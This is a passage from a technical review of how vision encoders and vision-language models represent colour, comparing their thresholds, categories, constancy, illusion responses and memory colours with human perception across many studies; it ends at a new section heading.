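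Some of the errors may come from miscounting rows and columns rather than misjudging colours. Across all the benchmark's tasks, which also include differences in size, rotation and position, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 52%. Its score rose to 74% when Weng and colleagues also accepted neighbouring cells as answers, and to 70% when they printed row and column numbers on the grid.

Reinforcement learning on similar grids helped even more, raising a small Qwen model's score on colour from 23% to 89.5%. The training also updated the model's vision encoder, so it is unclear whether the model learned to detect smaller differences or to make better use of information it already had.

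The format of the answer can have an even larger effect. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models Is a Readout Limit*, Frontera Del Valle (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-4B four coloured squares and asked for the colour at one location. The model was right 84% of the time when the options were six colour words, but only 22% of the time when the same six colours were described as CIELAB hue angles, not far above the 17% expected from guessing. The images were the same, so the change in how the options were described must have caused the drop.

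This makes it risky to infer a threshold from any one question format. This is less of a problem for the workshop study because CIEDE2000 predicted performance best in all three of its tasks. A bias towards answering "same", for example, could distort one task but would be less likely to favour the same formula in the other two.

### Reconciling embeddings and answers

Different readouts are a likely reason that studies of embeddings and studies of answers give different impressions. Cosine distance combines all of an embedding's entries in a fixed way, even if only a few carry fine colour information. A linear probe can pick out those few, and so can the language model that receives the encoder's output. This explanation fits the results of Hedjar and colleagues, who used probes to find human-like asymmetries in networks not trained on colour discrimination.

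The studies also use different standards. A model only has to resemble people more closely than it resembles the pixel measures for CIEDE2000 to be the best of several predictors, whereas overlap with a human ellipse depends on the exact shape of the model's region. A model equally sensitive in every direction in CIELAB might well pass the first test, but its regions would be circles rather than ellipses.

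The models also differ, as Ehab and colleagues list neither Gemini 3 Flash nor Qwen3-VL among their encoders. But it would be premature to attribute the disagreement to differences between models or readouts while the overlap scores are in doubt. For now, the workshop study is better evidence about human-like sensitivity, although it concerns two models' answers and not vision encoders in general.

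A direct comparison would use one vision-language model and the same pairs of colours throughout. Researchers could measure thresholds from its answers, from linear probes on its encoder and from cosine distance, and then do the same with pixel values. If the probes and answers matched human thresholds but cosine distance did not, the distance measure would be the cause of the mismatch.

Measured human thresholds would be a better reference for just-noticeable differences than ellipses calculated from CIEDE2000, which is based largely on colour differences above threshold. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* provides a suitable dataset. The paper's statistical model predicts how well a person can distinguish any pair of colours in the measured range, and the researchers checked its predictions with 6,000 further trials per participant.

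## Comparisons of colour categories

People can distinguish nearly two million colours but recall only about thirty colour categories, according to estimates that Akbarinia (2025) cites in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*. A model could therefore match human discrimination thresholds closely and still group colours differently. To test whether a model groups colours as people do, researchers need a procedure in which the category borders come from the network, because a probe trained on colour names would learn the human borders from its labels.

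### Moving the training colours

De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, took a ResNet-18 trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs and replaced its output layer with one that classifies colours. They trained only the new layer, using images of the word "color" on a grey background. The word's hue came from one of several narrow bands spaced evenly around the HSV colour wheel. They then tested hues from the whole wheel and recorded where the network's output switched from one band to the next.

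The test is whether these borders move with the bands. Suppose two neighbouring bands lie at 60° and 120°, with the border between them at 90°. Moving both bands by 20° should move the border to 110° if the network represents hue as an even continuum, but leave it at 90° if the network has a category border there. The experiment used four to nine bands, with 150 positions for each number of bands, and so required training 900 output layers.

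The borders clustered at seven places on the colour wheel. To measure their stability, the team took pairs of results from different band positions and calculated how far one had to be rotated to best fit the other, with less rotation indicating more stable borders. The rotations overlapped by 74% with those of a network trained directly on the seven categories, and by 48% with those of a simulation in which the borders moved with the bands. The tested network was therefore closer to having categories than to an even continuum, but it matched neither exactly.

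A second method gave borders that agreed with the earlier ones except between green and turquoise. The team started with 100 random sets of seven borders. For each set, they briefly trained an output layer to put the colours just inside two neighbouring borders into the same class, which should be easiest when no real category border lies between those colours. They then kept and recombined the sets that the network learned best, repeating the process for 40 generations.

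A reviewer of the first version of De Vries and colleagues' paper objected that it included no experiments on people. The published version has one, in which ten observers, two of them authors, matched a coloured ring to the most similar of seven discs. The discs' hues moved around the colour wheel, as the training bands had. The observers' category borders, like the network's, were fairly stable. In both, green was the widest category and the categories between red and yellow were narrow. The significance test shows only that the observers agreed with one another, so the evidence that people match the network is mainly a comparison of the two sets of borders by eye.

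The team also changed the network, its training and the test images:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Grey words and varying brightness in the background | Similar borders, some slightly shifted |
| Training on ImageNet to tell natural from man-made scenes | Some stable borders, but no human-like division of the wheel |
| Training on objects with randomly shifted hues | Answers no longer follow the order of the wheel |
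| Random weights | Noisy answers that follow the wheel, with a slight tendency towards stable borders |
| Nine other object-recognition networks | Broadly similar results, except in VGG19 |
| Grouping ImageNet's saturated pixels into seven hue clusters, without a network | Many of the same borders, but not all |

The borders therefore depend on the task as well as on the colours in the photographs. Given the random network's result, architecture and input may also contribute.

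The unevenness of the HSV wheel can also make borders stable. The step in CIELAB is much larger from cyan to blue than from yellow to green. Where colour changes quickly, a border moves only a short way around the wheel as the bands shift, so borders would bunch up there even in a system with no categories. The border between cyan and blue was indeed strongly stable in all the architectures, but it was among the less stable borders when the team later moved the bands around inside each category. The simulation of moving borders assumed an even continuum, so running the procedure on CIELAB coordinates would be a fairer comparison.

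### Categories without colour words

De Vries and colleagues conclude that colour categories can emerge as a side effect of learning to recognise objects, without naming colours. Their network never received a colour word, so this conclusion is reasonable if the borders mark real categories. It is narrower than the claim that categories can arise without language, because people chose ImageNet's object classes and labelled its photographs, and in the scene experiment changing the labels changed how the network divided the colours.

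*The origin of color categories* found that macaques do not share any colour categories with one another, even though they have the same visual encoding systems as humans. One monkey had a private category. The researchers suggest that shared categories require language or a similar cognitive mechanism.

The two findings are compatible if vision can produce categories in an individual but can't make individuals agree on them. The networks' agreement with one another isn't evidence against this, because they all learned the same labels from much the same photographs.

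### Choosing the odd one out

Akbarinia compared how much of human colour categorisation is reproduced by networks with and without language. The stimuli were geometric shapes in the colours of 320 Munsell chips. A linear classifier received a frozen network's activity for four images and learned to pick the one whose colour differed from the rest. Its training colours were random, so it learned nothing about human categories.

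The test used odd-one-out questions with no correct answer. To categorise an orange-red chip, for example, Akbarinia showed the classifier two images in that colour alongside one in typical red and one in typical orange. If the classifier chose the orange image as the odd one out, the chip counted as red in that trial. Akbarinia tested each chip against all 28 pairs of eight typical colours, using 2,904 shapes and two arrangements, for 162,624 trials per chip. The category that won most often became the network's answer.

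The scores cover 209 chips that at least one of two human studies had categorised. The baseline gives each chip the category of the nearest typical colour in RGB.

| System | Chips in the same category as people |
|---|---|
| Nearest typical colour in RGB | 68% |
| ResNet50 trained on ImageNet | 68% |
| Best result from an ImageNet network | 76% |
| Best result from CLIP's image encoder | 89% |
| Best result from CLIP with its text encoder | 95% |

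For the last row, Akbarinia used CLIP to choose which of eight phrases, such as "This is a red shape", best fitted the image. The paper's abstract says that vision networks predict about 80% of the human data, slightly higher than the 76% in its results.

Pixel values alone were enough to achieve most of what the ImageNet networks did. The networks' best result was eight percentage points above the baseline, and the ResNet50 did no better than the baseline. Akbarinia still argues that the input colour space is not the main cause of these results, because the baseline's score fell to about a third when only confident answers counted, while the networks' scores barely changed. But the baseline is a nearest-colour rule, which has no natural measure of confidence, so the size of this drop depends on how one converts distances into confidence.

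CLIP's result is stronger. The project page *Categorical Colour Perception in artificial networks* reports error rates of about 30% for nearest-colour rules in several other colour spaces, including CIELAB. CLIP's image encoder had an error rate of only 11%, so its categories are closer to human ones than those the nearest-colour rules produce in any of these spaces.

Akbarinia also compared the networks with data on how consistently British and German adults name each colour. CLIP's image encoder correlated with these data at up to 0.63, nearly as high as the 0.67 between the two groups, while the ImageNet networks reached 0.35. CLIP therefore also captured some of the difference between clear and borderline examples of a colour.

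Akbarinia concludes that colour categories are a language-independent representation that language helps to shape. Language independence is hard to establish with CLIP, because testing its image encoder without words doesn't remove the influence of the captions it learned from. CLIP's different training photographs may also account for part of the 13-point gap.

### What language adds

Gokan and Shapiro (2026), in *Alignment and Refinement*, looked at the role of language in a larger sample of 21 networks, some trained on images alone and others on images and text. They used patches of equal luminance that differed only in hue and covered the whole CIELUV hue circle. At every layer, they measured how well the network's activity distinguished pairs of hues. Categories are thought to compress differences between their members and exaggerate differences across their borders, so they used these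 measurements to estimate which hues were typical of a category.

Networks trained with text quickly converged on similar locations for the categories, and distinctions that were faint in the image-only networks were stronger in them. Language did not add any new categories, which suggests that CLIP's advantage in the odd-one-out test could come from sharper versions of categories that image-only networks already have.

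The support is limited because Gokan and Shapiro measured agreement between networks, not with people, and their conference abstract gives no effect sizes. They attribute one result to efficient coding of the input: in the first layer, both kinds of network had categories centred on cyan, magenta and yellow. These are also the three colours that sRGB makes by turning two channels fully on, so a pixel baseline would help show how much of the structure comes from the image format.

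Vision-language models can name colours directly. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) asked six of them to name each of the 330 survey chips in one word. The models' names matched human data for 83% to 100% of the 111 highly saturated, typical chips, and matched two formulas fitted to human naming for 64% to 83% of the full set. Some of this drop is expected, because people also agree less about untypical colours, while each formula assigns every chip a single name.

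These answers depend on the language model as well as the vision encoder, so they do not directly reveal the encoder's categories. Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that colour names changed with the size of the language model across four InternVL models with the same vision encoder. A model's border between two colours could therefore be in an unusual place because of its vocabulary, even if its encoder represents the colours much as other models' encoders do. The names also changed when the same colours appeared on different 3D objects.

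### Soft borders in eleven encoders

All these tests assign each colour to one category, but people often see a colour as partly blue and partly green. Igali and Shamoi compared eleven encoders with COLIBRI's graded categories, using the 330 survey chips, rendered both as flat patches and as shaded spheres.

Two of their measures concern hard categories, with each chip assigned to its strongest COLIBRI category. For the first, an algorithm sorts the embeddings into clusters without seeing the labels. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) then measures how well the clusters match the categories, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The second, the silhouette score, compares a chip's average distance a to its own category with its average distance b to the nearest other category:

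s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If the distances are 0.20 and 0.22, the score is 0.09. The other category is only slightly farther away, so the two categories are barely separate.

The remaining measures use graded membership. "Match" in the table is the rank correlation between distances in the encoder and distances in COLIBRI. "Controlled match" is the partial correlation controlling for CIEDE2000.

| Encoder | Training | ARI, spheres | Silhouette, spheres | Match, patches | Match, spheres | Controlled match, patches | Controlled match, spheres |
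|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-large | Masked patches | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| MAE-base | Masked patches | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| DINOv2-base | Self-distillation | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-B | Captions | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| DINOv2-large | Self-distillation | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
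| SigLIP-2-L | Captions | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| CLIP-L | Captions | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| SigLIP-L | Captions | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| OpenCLIP-L | Captions | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.16 | −0.03 |

The encoders divide the colours about equally well by the hard-category scores. Every ARI is between 0.27 and 0.36, with overlapping confidence intervals. The silhouette scores are all low, so by this measure no encoder forms compact groups.

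The graded scores clearly separate the two masked autoencoders from the other encoders. On spheres, their confidence intervals don't overlap with those of any other encoder, before or after controlling for CIEDE2000. Encoders trained on captions have no general advantage here, unlike in Akbarinia's test. After the control, OpenCLIP-L's match is about zero on spheres but 0.16 on flat patches.

COLIBRI's distances make the graded scores harder to interpret. Two colours with no category in common have a cosine distance of 1, so a clear red is as far from a clear orange as from a clear blue. Only neighbouring hues share categories, so most pairs of chips are probably tied at this maximum. The match therefore mainly measures whether an encoder keeps similar colours closer together than all the others, and it provides little evidence of how the encoder orders the larger differences.

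The ties also lower the highest possible score. If a share q of the pairs is tied and an encoder has no ties of its own, its rank correlation can't exceed √(1 − q³). The limit would be 0.81 with 70% of the pairs tied and 0.70 with 80%. The masked autoencoders' 0.67 might be close to the maximum, and the other encoders' scores are closer to it than they look.

### From the first layer to the last

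In Igali and Shamoi's study, the match with COLIBRI was already present in the early layers, but only the masked autoencoders kept it towards the output. The masked autoencoders also had the highest match at nearly every depth. The match declined in DINOv2 much as it did in the encoders trained on captions. In the larger ImageNet classifier, it dropped sharply in the middle layers and stayed low, while in the smaller one it partly recovered.

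Akbarinia found no human-like categories in the first layer of any network, and agreement with people peaked in the middle layers before falling. De Vries and colleagues, by contrast, found their category borders already present in the first part of the ResNet-18, although the border between cyan and blue became much stronger in later parts.

The studies may disagree partly because they define success differently. An early layer can have stable category borders that differ from human ones, as Gokan and Shapiro's cyan, magenta and yellow categories suggest. Such a layer would pass De Vries and colleagues' stability test but fail Akbarinia's comparison with human labels. This does not explain Igali and Shamoi's high early scores, which may result from the way COLIBRI is calculated.

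### Where the masked autoencoders' lead comes from

Igali and Shamoi suggest that masked autoencoders do well because rebuilding pixels requires them to retain colour, but the training regimes also differ in other ways. The closest comparison in their table is with the two ImageNet classifiers, which have the same architecture, sizes and patch size. On spheres, the masked autoencoders lead by 0.11 in the smaller size and 0.22 in the larger.

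Even in this comparison, the masked autoencoders' embedding is an average over all patches, while the classifiers' comes from the class token. This difference in readout is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because the masked autoencoders also led at nearly every depth when Igali and Shamoi averaged over patches in every encoder.

The human reference is a more serious problem. Shamoi and colleagues collected their main judgements of hue on 45 saturated colours at a single intensity. They tested saturation on 26 shades of red, and intensity on 29 greys. No participant in these experiments categorised a dark, muted green. COLIBRI categorises such colours by multiplying their memberships for hue, saturation and intensity, so the border between medium and highly saturated yellow falls at the saturation value participants chose for reds.

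COLIBRI combines these judgements using HSI coordinates, which come directly from pixel values. An encoder could therefore match COLIBRI partly by preserving those values, and controlling for CIEDE2000 doesn't rule this out.

The layer profiles support this explanation. Encoders trained on captions had a high match at the input embedding, which is normally little more than a weighted sum of pixel values. We would expect this if COLIBRI resembles the pixel values. The masked autoencoders' flat profile could then mean that they preserve the input colour while the other encoders gradually discard it. The remaining lead need not be an artefact, since COLIBRI also contains human judgements about hue borders.

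### The colour of the object and the background

Igali and Shamoi ran an experiment with natural images that did not use COLIBRI. They used small photographs from the MegaCOIN dataset, in which people had labelled the foreground object and the background with one of eleven colour terms each. They trained one linear probe for the foreground label and another for the background label, and compared the probes' accuracies on 7,744 images that had both labels.

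| Training | Advantage of object colour over background colour |
|---|---|
| Captions | 12 to 14 percentage points |
| ImageNet labels or self-distillation | 7 to 11 points |
| Masked patches | 0 to 2 points |

Encoders trained on captions were the most accurate for the object's colour, and masked autoencoders were the most accurate for the background's. Embedding size doesn't explain the difference, because DINOv2-large has embeddings of the same size as MAE-large but had the lowest accuracy of all on backgrounds. Igali and Shamoi conclude that masked autoencoders represent colour across the whole image, while training on captions ties it more closely to the object. This makes sense, since captions usually describe objects. The difference doesn't make either kind of encoder more human-like, because people can report both colours.

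Some of the advantage for object colour may come from recognising the object. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that linear probes could predict an object's usual colour from images that showed it in greyscale or in a different colour. The training and test images contained different object classes, so the probes couldn't memorise which colour went with which class.

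Igali and Shamoi describe ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which would allow the same kind of object to appear in both the training and test sets. A probe could then learn that bananas are usually yellow and score well without using the colour in the photograph. Encoders that identify objects well would benefit most. Testing the same probes on greyscale versions of the images would show how much of the 12 to 14 points comes from object identity.

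### Conflicting results on reconstruction

Akbarinia's second experiment is a better test of whether the training task causes human-like categories, because the networks differed only in the task they were trained on. It used 24 networks from the Taskonomy project, all with the same architecture and trained on the same four million images, mostly of indoor scenes. The odd-one-out test was the same as before.

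Depending on the network, the best layer matched human categories on 16% to 82% of the chips. Networks trained on semantic tasks such as object classification did best, followed by those trained on 3D tasks such as estimating depth. Networks trained on 2D tasks, such as denoising and reproducing the input image, scored close to chance and below the RGB baseline of 68%. This is almost the reverse of Igali and Shamoi's ranking, in which the networks that reconstruct images came first.

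A network trained to reproduce its input needs colour information to do so, so a lack of that information can't explain the low scores. Either the network's activity groups colours very differently from the way people do, or the linear classifier failed to learn the odd-one-out task from that activity. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary trials, where one image is different, would help to distinguish these explanations.

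Masked autoencoders might also differ from ordinary ones, because a network can copy a visible image without learning what it shows, but can fill in a hidden part of a banana more easily if it has learned something about bananas. Masked training could therefore encourage some of the same structure as the semantic tasks that did well in Taskonomy. But Akbarinia compared networks with human labels for individual chips, while Igali and Shamoi used a reference that extends a few human judgements through pixel-based coordinates. Until masked autoencoders also do well against human labels, their lead is better evidence that they preserve colour than that they categorise it as people do.

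## Tests where pixel values and perceived colour disagree

On uniform patches, it is hard to tell whether an encoder represents pixel values or perceived colour, because the two are nearly interchangeable. A pixel baseline measures this overlap but can't remove it. Researchers can avoid the problem by using images in which pixel values and perceived colour disagree. For example, a white shirt at sunset reflects orange light but still looks white, and two identical grey squares look different on different backgrounds. A probe's predictions for such images can't match both the pixel values and the perceived colour.

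### One surface under different lights

Colour constancy is the ability to see a surface as the same colour when the light on it changes. In *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a task that requires it. They rendered a simple room with six coloured patches on the back wall and an object floating in front. The object had one of 2,115 shapes and the reflectance of one of 1,600 Munsell chips, and the light had one of 279 natural spectra. The networks had to identify the chip from simulated cone responses. A change of light often shifted the object's colour by more than the distance between neighbouring chips, so the networks could not succeed by matching the incoming colour alone.

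The team tested the networks on 330 of the chips under four new lights. In other tests, they removed the patches, gave the patches the colours they would have under neutral light, or put an object lit by a coloured light into a room lit by a neutral one. The table gives median accuracies. Guessing would give an accuracy below 0.1%. The last column shows how well each network's geometry fits Munsell's hue, chroma and lightness.

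| Network | Normal scene | No patches | Misleading patches | Misleading room | Best fit to Munsell space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCC | 75% | 40% | 25% | 0% | 91% |
| ResCC | 85% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 53% or less |
| MobileNet | 95% | 95% | 85% | 0% | 53% or less |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 95% | 87.5% | 0% | 53% or less |
| VGG-11 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 0% | 53% |

All five networks relied on the surroundings to work out the colour of the light. DeepCC, a small network with five layers before its output, also relied heavily on the patches, while the others relied on them very little. People would fail in the misleading room too, because nothing in it shows what light falls on the object.

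To measure the geometry, Flachot and colleagues averaged the network's activity for each chip over images and calculated the distances between chips. They reduced these distances to three dimensions and rotated the result to fit the Munsell coordinates as closely as possible. The score is the share of variance that the fit explains. The cone responses alone scored 66%. DeepCC rose from 63% in its first layer to 91% in its fourth, where the hues formed a circle and lightness had its own axis. No layer of the other four networks exceeded 53%, so their geometry matched Munsell's less closely than their input's did.

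The training labels can't explain DeepCC's human-like ordering of colours, because training penalised a wrong answer equally whether the chosen chip was next to the right one or on the opposite side of the colour space. The architecture seems to matter more, because ResCC, a small network with a different design, fitted Munsell space worse than DeepCC with both trained and random weights.

Performing a perceptual task therefore doesn't guarantee that a network arranges colours as people perceive them. Each of these networks ends in a linear classifier, so a linear probe could identify the chips in VGG-11 almost perfectly while RSA found a poor match with Munsell space. Both results would be correct, because the network encodes surface colour but doesn't reproduce the perceived similarities between colours.

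This result has two limits. The fit uses only the three dimensions with the most variance, and in ResCC's last layer these account for 54% of the differences between chips, so some of Munsell's structure could lie in the rest. The averaging also combined images under a neutral light and four coloured lights on opposite sides of it, so the shifts the lights caused would largely cancel out. A system without colour constancy could therefore fit Munsell space well. The score measures whether a network orders colours as people do, and constancy needs a separate test.

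The team ran such a test on DeepCC by training a linear probe on each layer to identify the chip. They scored the probes with a constancy index:

CCI = 1 − (distance between the chosen and the correct chip) / (colour shift caused by the light)

If the light shifts a colour by 10 CIELAB units and the probe picks a chip 2 units from the right one, the constancy index is 0.8. A probe that did not correct for the light would score about 0. The index rose steadily from layer to layer, so DeepCC has no single stage at which constancy appears.

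DeepCC's own answers had an average index of 0.86 under yellowish light and 0.64 under reddish light. People also seem to compensate better for changes between yellow and blue, the direction in which daylight varies most. The network's training lights varied mainly in this direction too, which probably explains its bias, and the variation in daylight may explain the human one.

*Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) compared a network with people on the same task. In virtual-reality scenes, 20 people memorised a grey lizard and then had to find it among five lizards under coloured light. The network estimated the surface colour of every pixel, and the team used these estimates to work out which lizard it would choose. Indoors, changing the colours of the surroundings to offset the light lowered the constancy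 index by 76 points out of 100 for people and by 87 for the network.

Across all conditions, the network agreed with people 0.76 times as much as people agreed with each other, compared with about 0.57 for the best classical algorithms. But when the researchers added coloured spheres to the outdoor scene, the index fell by 14 points for people and 64 for the network. They attribute some of the network's drop to their scoring, which becomes unstable when the network gives the five lizards similar colours. The study can't show whether perceptual geometry emerges by itself, since the network was trained to output CIELAB coordinates and minimise CIEDE2000 error.

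### Identical pixels that look different

Illusions reverse the constancy test by keeping the pixels the same while the percept changes. In a contrast illusion, for example, a square on a bright background looks darker than an identical square on a dark one. Famous illusions are poor tests of vision-language models because many web pages explain them. A model could answer that the squares are the same, or that people see one as darker, without examining the image.

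Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024), in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, avoided this by generating 19,000 new images, about half of them controls without an illusion. In one image, the two "squares" are walls on either side of a baseball player. Five people judged each image, and an image counted as an illusion only if at least three gave the illusory answer. The team first fine-tuned the models on controls to teach them to find the regions and compare their colours. The models then answered more than 75% of the control questions correctly, but did much worse on the illusions.

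The table shows how one of the models, LLaVA-1.5, answered questions explicitly about pixel values. In the stripe illusions, black stripes interrupt the two regions. In the filter illusions, a coloured filter leaves no pixels of an object's original colour, but people still see that colour.

| Illusion | Answer matches pixels | Answer matches people | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 35% | 41% | 23% |
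| Stripe | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Filter | 20% | 68% | 12% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that all the models they studied have human-like biases. For LLaVA, the evidence is stronger for some illusions than for others. The contrast and stripe questions had three options, so guessing would give each option about a third of the answers. LLaVA's answers were close to this split on the stripe questions and favoured the human answer only slightly on the contrast questions. Asking about human perception instead of pixel values made little difference.

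The filter result is much stronger, but it has two possible explanations. The model might compensate for the filter, as people do, or it might label a fire engine red because fire engines usually are. Both people and LLaVA gave the illusory answer most often for complex scenes and least often for single objects. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign of prior knowledge, but complex scenes also contain more clues to the filter's colour. Testing objects with no typical colour, such as shirts, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

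To test whether a bias can arise without language, the team trained several vision-only networks to identify the darker of two rectangles, using 6,000 images without illusions. The networks were over 95% accurate on new illusion-free images and less accurate on illusions. They had no text from which to learn about illusions, so such errors don't require that knowledge. However, the score measures agreement with the pixel values, so a lower score doesn't show that the networks erred in the same direction as people. The contrast illusion is also strongest when the rectangles and their background have similar colours, which may make the comparison harder even without an illusion.

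Another way to test whether a model is seeing an image or remembering a known answer is to change a famous illusion so that the usual answer becomes wrong. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, did this with 27 classic illusions of size, orientation and colour. For example, if the original contained two equal squares, the changed version contained visibly unequal ones. The researchers also made controls without the misleading surroundings, and counted an answer as correct only if the model also answered the opposite question correctly.

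| GPT-5's accuracy | Original | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| With the illusion | 92% | 4% |
| Without the misleading surroundings | 97% | 52% |

GPT-5, a 2025 model, mostly gave the textbook answer whatever the image showed, which made it look as if the illusions didn't fool it. Memory isn't the only problem, because GPT-5 also missed about half of the differences in the controls, which had no illusion. Its accuracy fell about twice as far with the illusions as with the controls. By contrast, the smallest Qwen model lost much less accuracy with the illusions than with the controls, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a limit of its visual processing. The figures combine all three kinds of illusion, so they don't show how well any model handles colour alone.

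A model's answers can't show whether it represents an illusion internally. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, therefore examined networks trained to remove noise from images, the basis of many image generators. They used 35 images, each with two regions that are the same colour but look different to people, and compared the networks' activity for the two regions layer by layer. In the middle layers of their main network, the difference in activity was two to four times as large as in versions of the images without the misleading context.

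Different activity for identical pixels shows that context affects the representation, but the effect need not resemble the human one. For grey contrast illusions, the activity in some layers followed a standard model of human brightness perception, with correlations of up to 0.78. For the 35 colour images, the average correlation was about zero. The brightness model doesn't cover colour, so this isn't evidence against a human-like colour illusion, but a human-like match has been shown only for brightness. Transferring the internal signal to images without an illusion had no measurable effect on the output pixels, so a test of outputs alone would have missed the signal.

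### The usual colour of an object in a grey photograph

Knowledge of objects can affect how people see colour. Witzel and Hansen, in *Memory effects on color perception*, use the term "memory color" for an object's typical colour, learned from experience. In *Memory Modulates Color Appearance* (Hansen and colleagues, 2006), participants adjusted the colours of fruit in photographs. According to Scientific American, all 14 made a banana slightly blue when trying to make it grey, because a truly grey banana still looked yellow to them. The effect was small, with settings 4 to 13% away from neutral grey.

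In *Decoding the Yellow of a Gray Banana*, Bannert and Bartels (2013) looked in the brain for memory colours, the usual colours of familiar objects. They scanned 18 people who viewed coloured rings and grey photographs of eight objects, including a banana, a strawberry and broccoli. They trained classifiers to distinguish brain responses to red, green, blue and yellow rings, then applied them to the responses to the grey objects. In primary visual cortex (V1), the classifiers predicted the object's usual colour 34% of the time in one half of the participants and 30% in the other, against 25% by chance. The participants were judging the direction of motion, so they had no reason to think about colour.

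These classifiers were trained only on real colours, so shape can't easily explain their success. The brain's response to a grey banana must have had something in common with its response to a yellow ring. *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* reports a similar result in three monkeys, with classifiers trained on coloured gratings and tested on grey objects, so the effect does not require language.

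*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* describes a search for memory colours in five encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder. The researchers collected up to five photographs for each of 708 kinds of object and labelled each kind with one of ten typical colours. They converted the photographs to greyscale and evened out their brightness, because brightness alone can reveal some colours. They then trained linear probes to predict the typical colour and tested them on kinds of object missing from the training set.

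At the best layer, the probes were right for 40 to 44% of the objects, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common colour. With the original colours, accuracy was 33 to 40 points higher. As a further check, the researchers also converted photographs of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, to grey. Probes could still predict the typical colour but not the new one, so the conversion had removed the visible colour.

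In 55 to 65% of cases, the colour predicted from the later layers of most encoders was the typical colour of the object that a second probe recognised. This suggests that object recognition accounts for much of the result. DINOv2's score also rose with model size, from 42 to 48%.

But the probes were trained on objects' typical colours, whereas the brain classifiers were trained on visible ones. A probe trained on typical colours can use any feature that correlates with them. If it learns that leafy things are usually green, it will correctly label an unfamiliar leafy vegetable as green, even if nothing in the encoder's activity resembles its response to green pixels. A probe that decodes "yellow" may therefore be detecting a kind of object that is usually yellow, rather than a representation of the colour.

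This difference affected Bannert and Bartels's results. In V4 and a neighbouring colour area, classifiers trained on rings were no better than chance at predicting memory colours. Accuracy rose to 37% when the researchers trained them on half of the grey objects and tested them on the other half. This second method is less strict and resembles the one used for the encoders.

Researchers could also run the stricter test on an encoder by training a probe on coloured patches and testing it on grey bananas, with grey objects of no typical colour as a control. Even a positive result would not show that the encoder represents the banana as yellow in the same way as it represents a yellow patch. People see a grey banana as very slightly yellow, so a strong yellow response would be less human-like than a weak one.

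Vision-language models' answers cannot replace such a test. When the researchers asked three models for the colour of the object in each grey photograph, only 15 to 23% of the answers were "gray". The other answers were not necessarily memory colours, since "white" is a reasonable description of a polar bear in a grey photograph. When asked for each object's typical colour, PaliGemma named it for only 4% of the objects, although a probe on its language model's activity predicted it for 43%.

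Training an encoder as part of a vision-language model can also change where a probe finds this information. In mPLUG-Owl's version of CLIP, accuracy fell from 43% to 31% for colour and from 64% to 7% for object recognition. Much of the lost accuracy returned in the language model's layers, so probing only the encoder would have underestimated what the full system represents.

### Answering as a colour-blind person

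The same pixels can also look different to different people. An Ishihara plate, used to diagnose colour blindness, shows a number made of coloured dots. On one plate, people with typical vision read 8, while people with red-green deficiencies often read 3. In *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods*, Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) showed six vision-language models 25 plates and told the models which type of vision to assume.

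GPT-4o gave the right number for typical vision on 90.5% of the plates. Its accuracy fell to 23.6% for protanopia, in which the long-wavelength cones are missing, and to 5.9% for deuteranopia, in which the medium-wavelength cones are missing. No other model exceeded 12% for either condition. A score of 5.9% means one correct plate out of 17. For GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT and mPLUG-Owl3, that was the plate everyone reads as 12. LLaVA-NeXT and mPLUG-Owl3 mostly repeated their answers for typical vision. Qwen2.5-VL answered 74 to most plates, and Phi-3.5 gave no numbers at all.

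Explaining the condition or giving an example made little difference. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on 10,000 artificial plates raised its score for typical vision to 71% but left the score for protanopia at 5.9%. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Hayashi and colleagues conclude that the models can't represent other people's colour perception, even though they can describe colour blindness correctly. This is a failure to simulate another person's vision, not a failure of perception, and people with typical vision would also struggle to do it from the plate alone. To test perception, researchers could recolour the plates to simulate colour blindness and check whether the models' answers change from 8 to 3.

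The team also reversed the task, giving the models a plate and a person's answer and asking which type of vision the person had. Four of the five models correctly identified protanopia in 72 to 86% of cases, but typical vision in only 4 to 36%. The fifth, Phi-3.5, was right about typical vision every time but about protanopia in only 3.5% of cases. The high scores therefore probably come from each model favouring one answer. LLaVA-NeXT's internal activity supports this explanation. When Hayashi and colleagues converted each layer's activity into probabilities for the possible diagnoses, the probabilities were nearly identical whichever diagnosis was correct.

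## Methods that find features without labels

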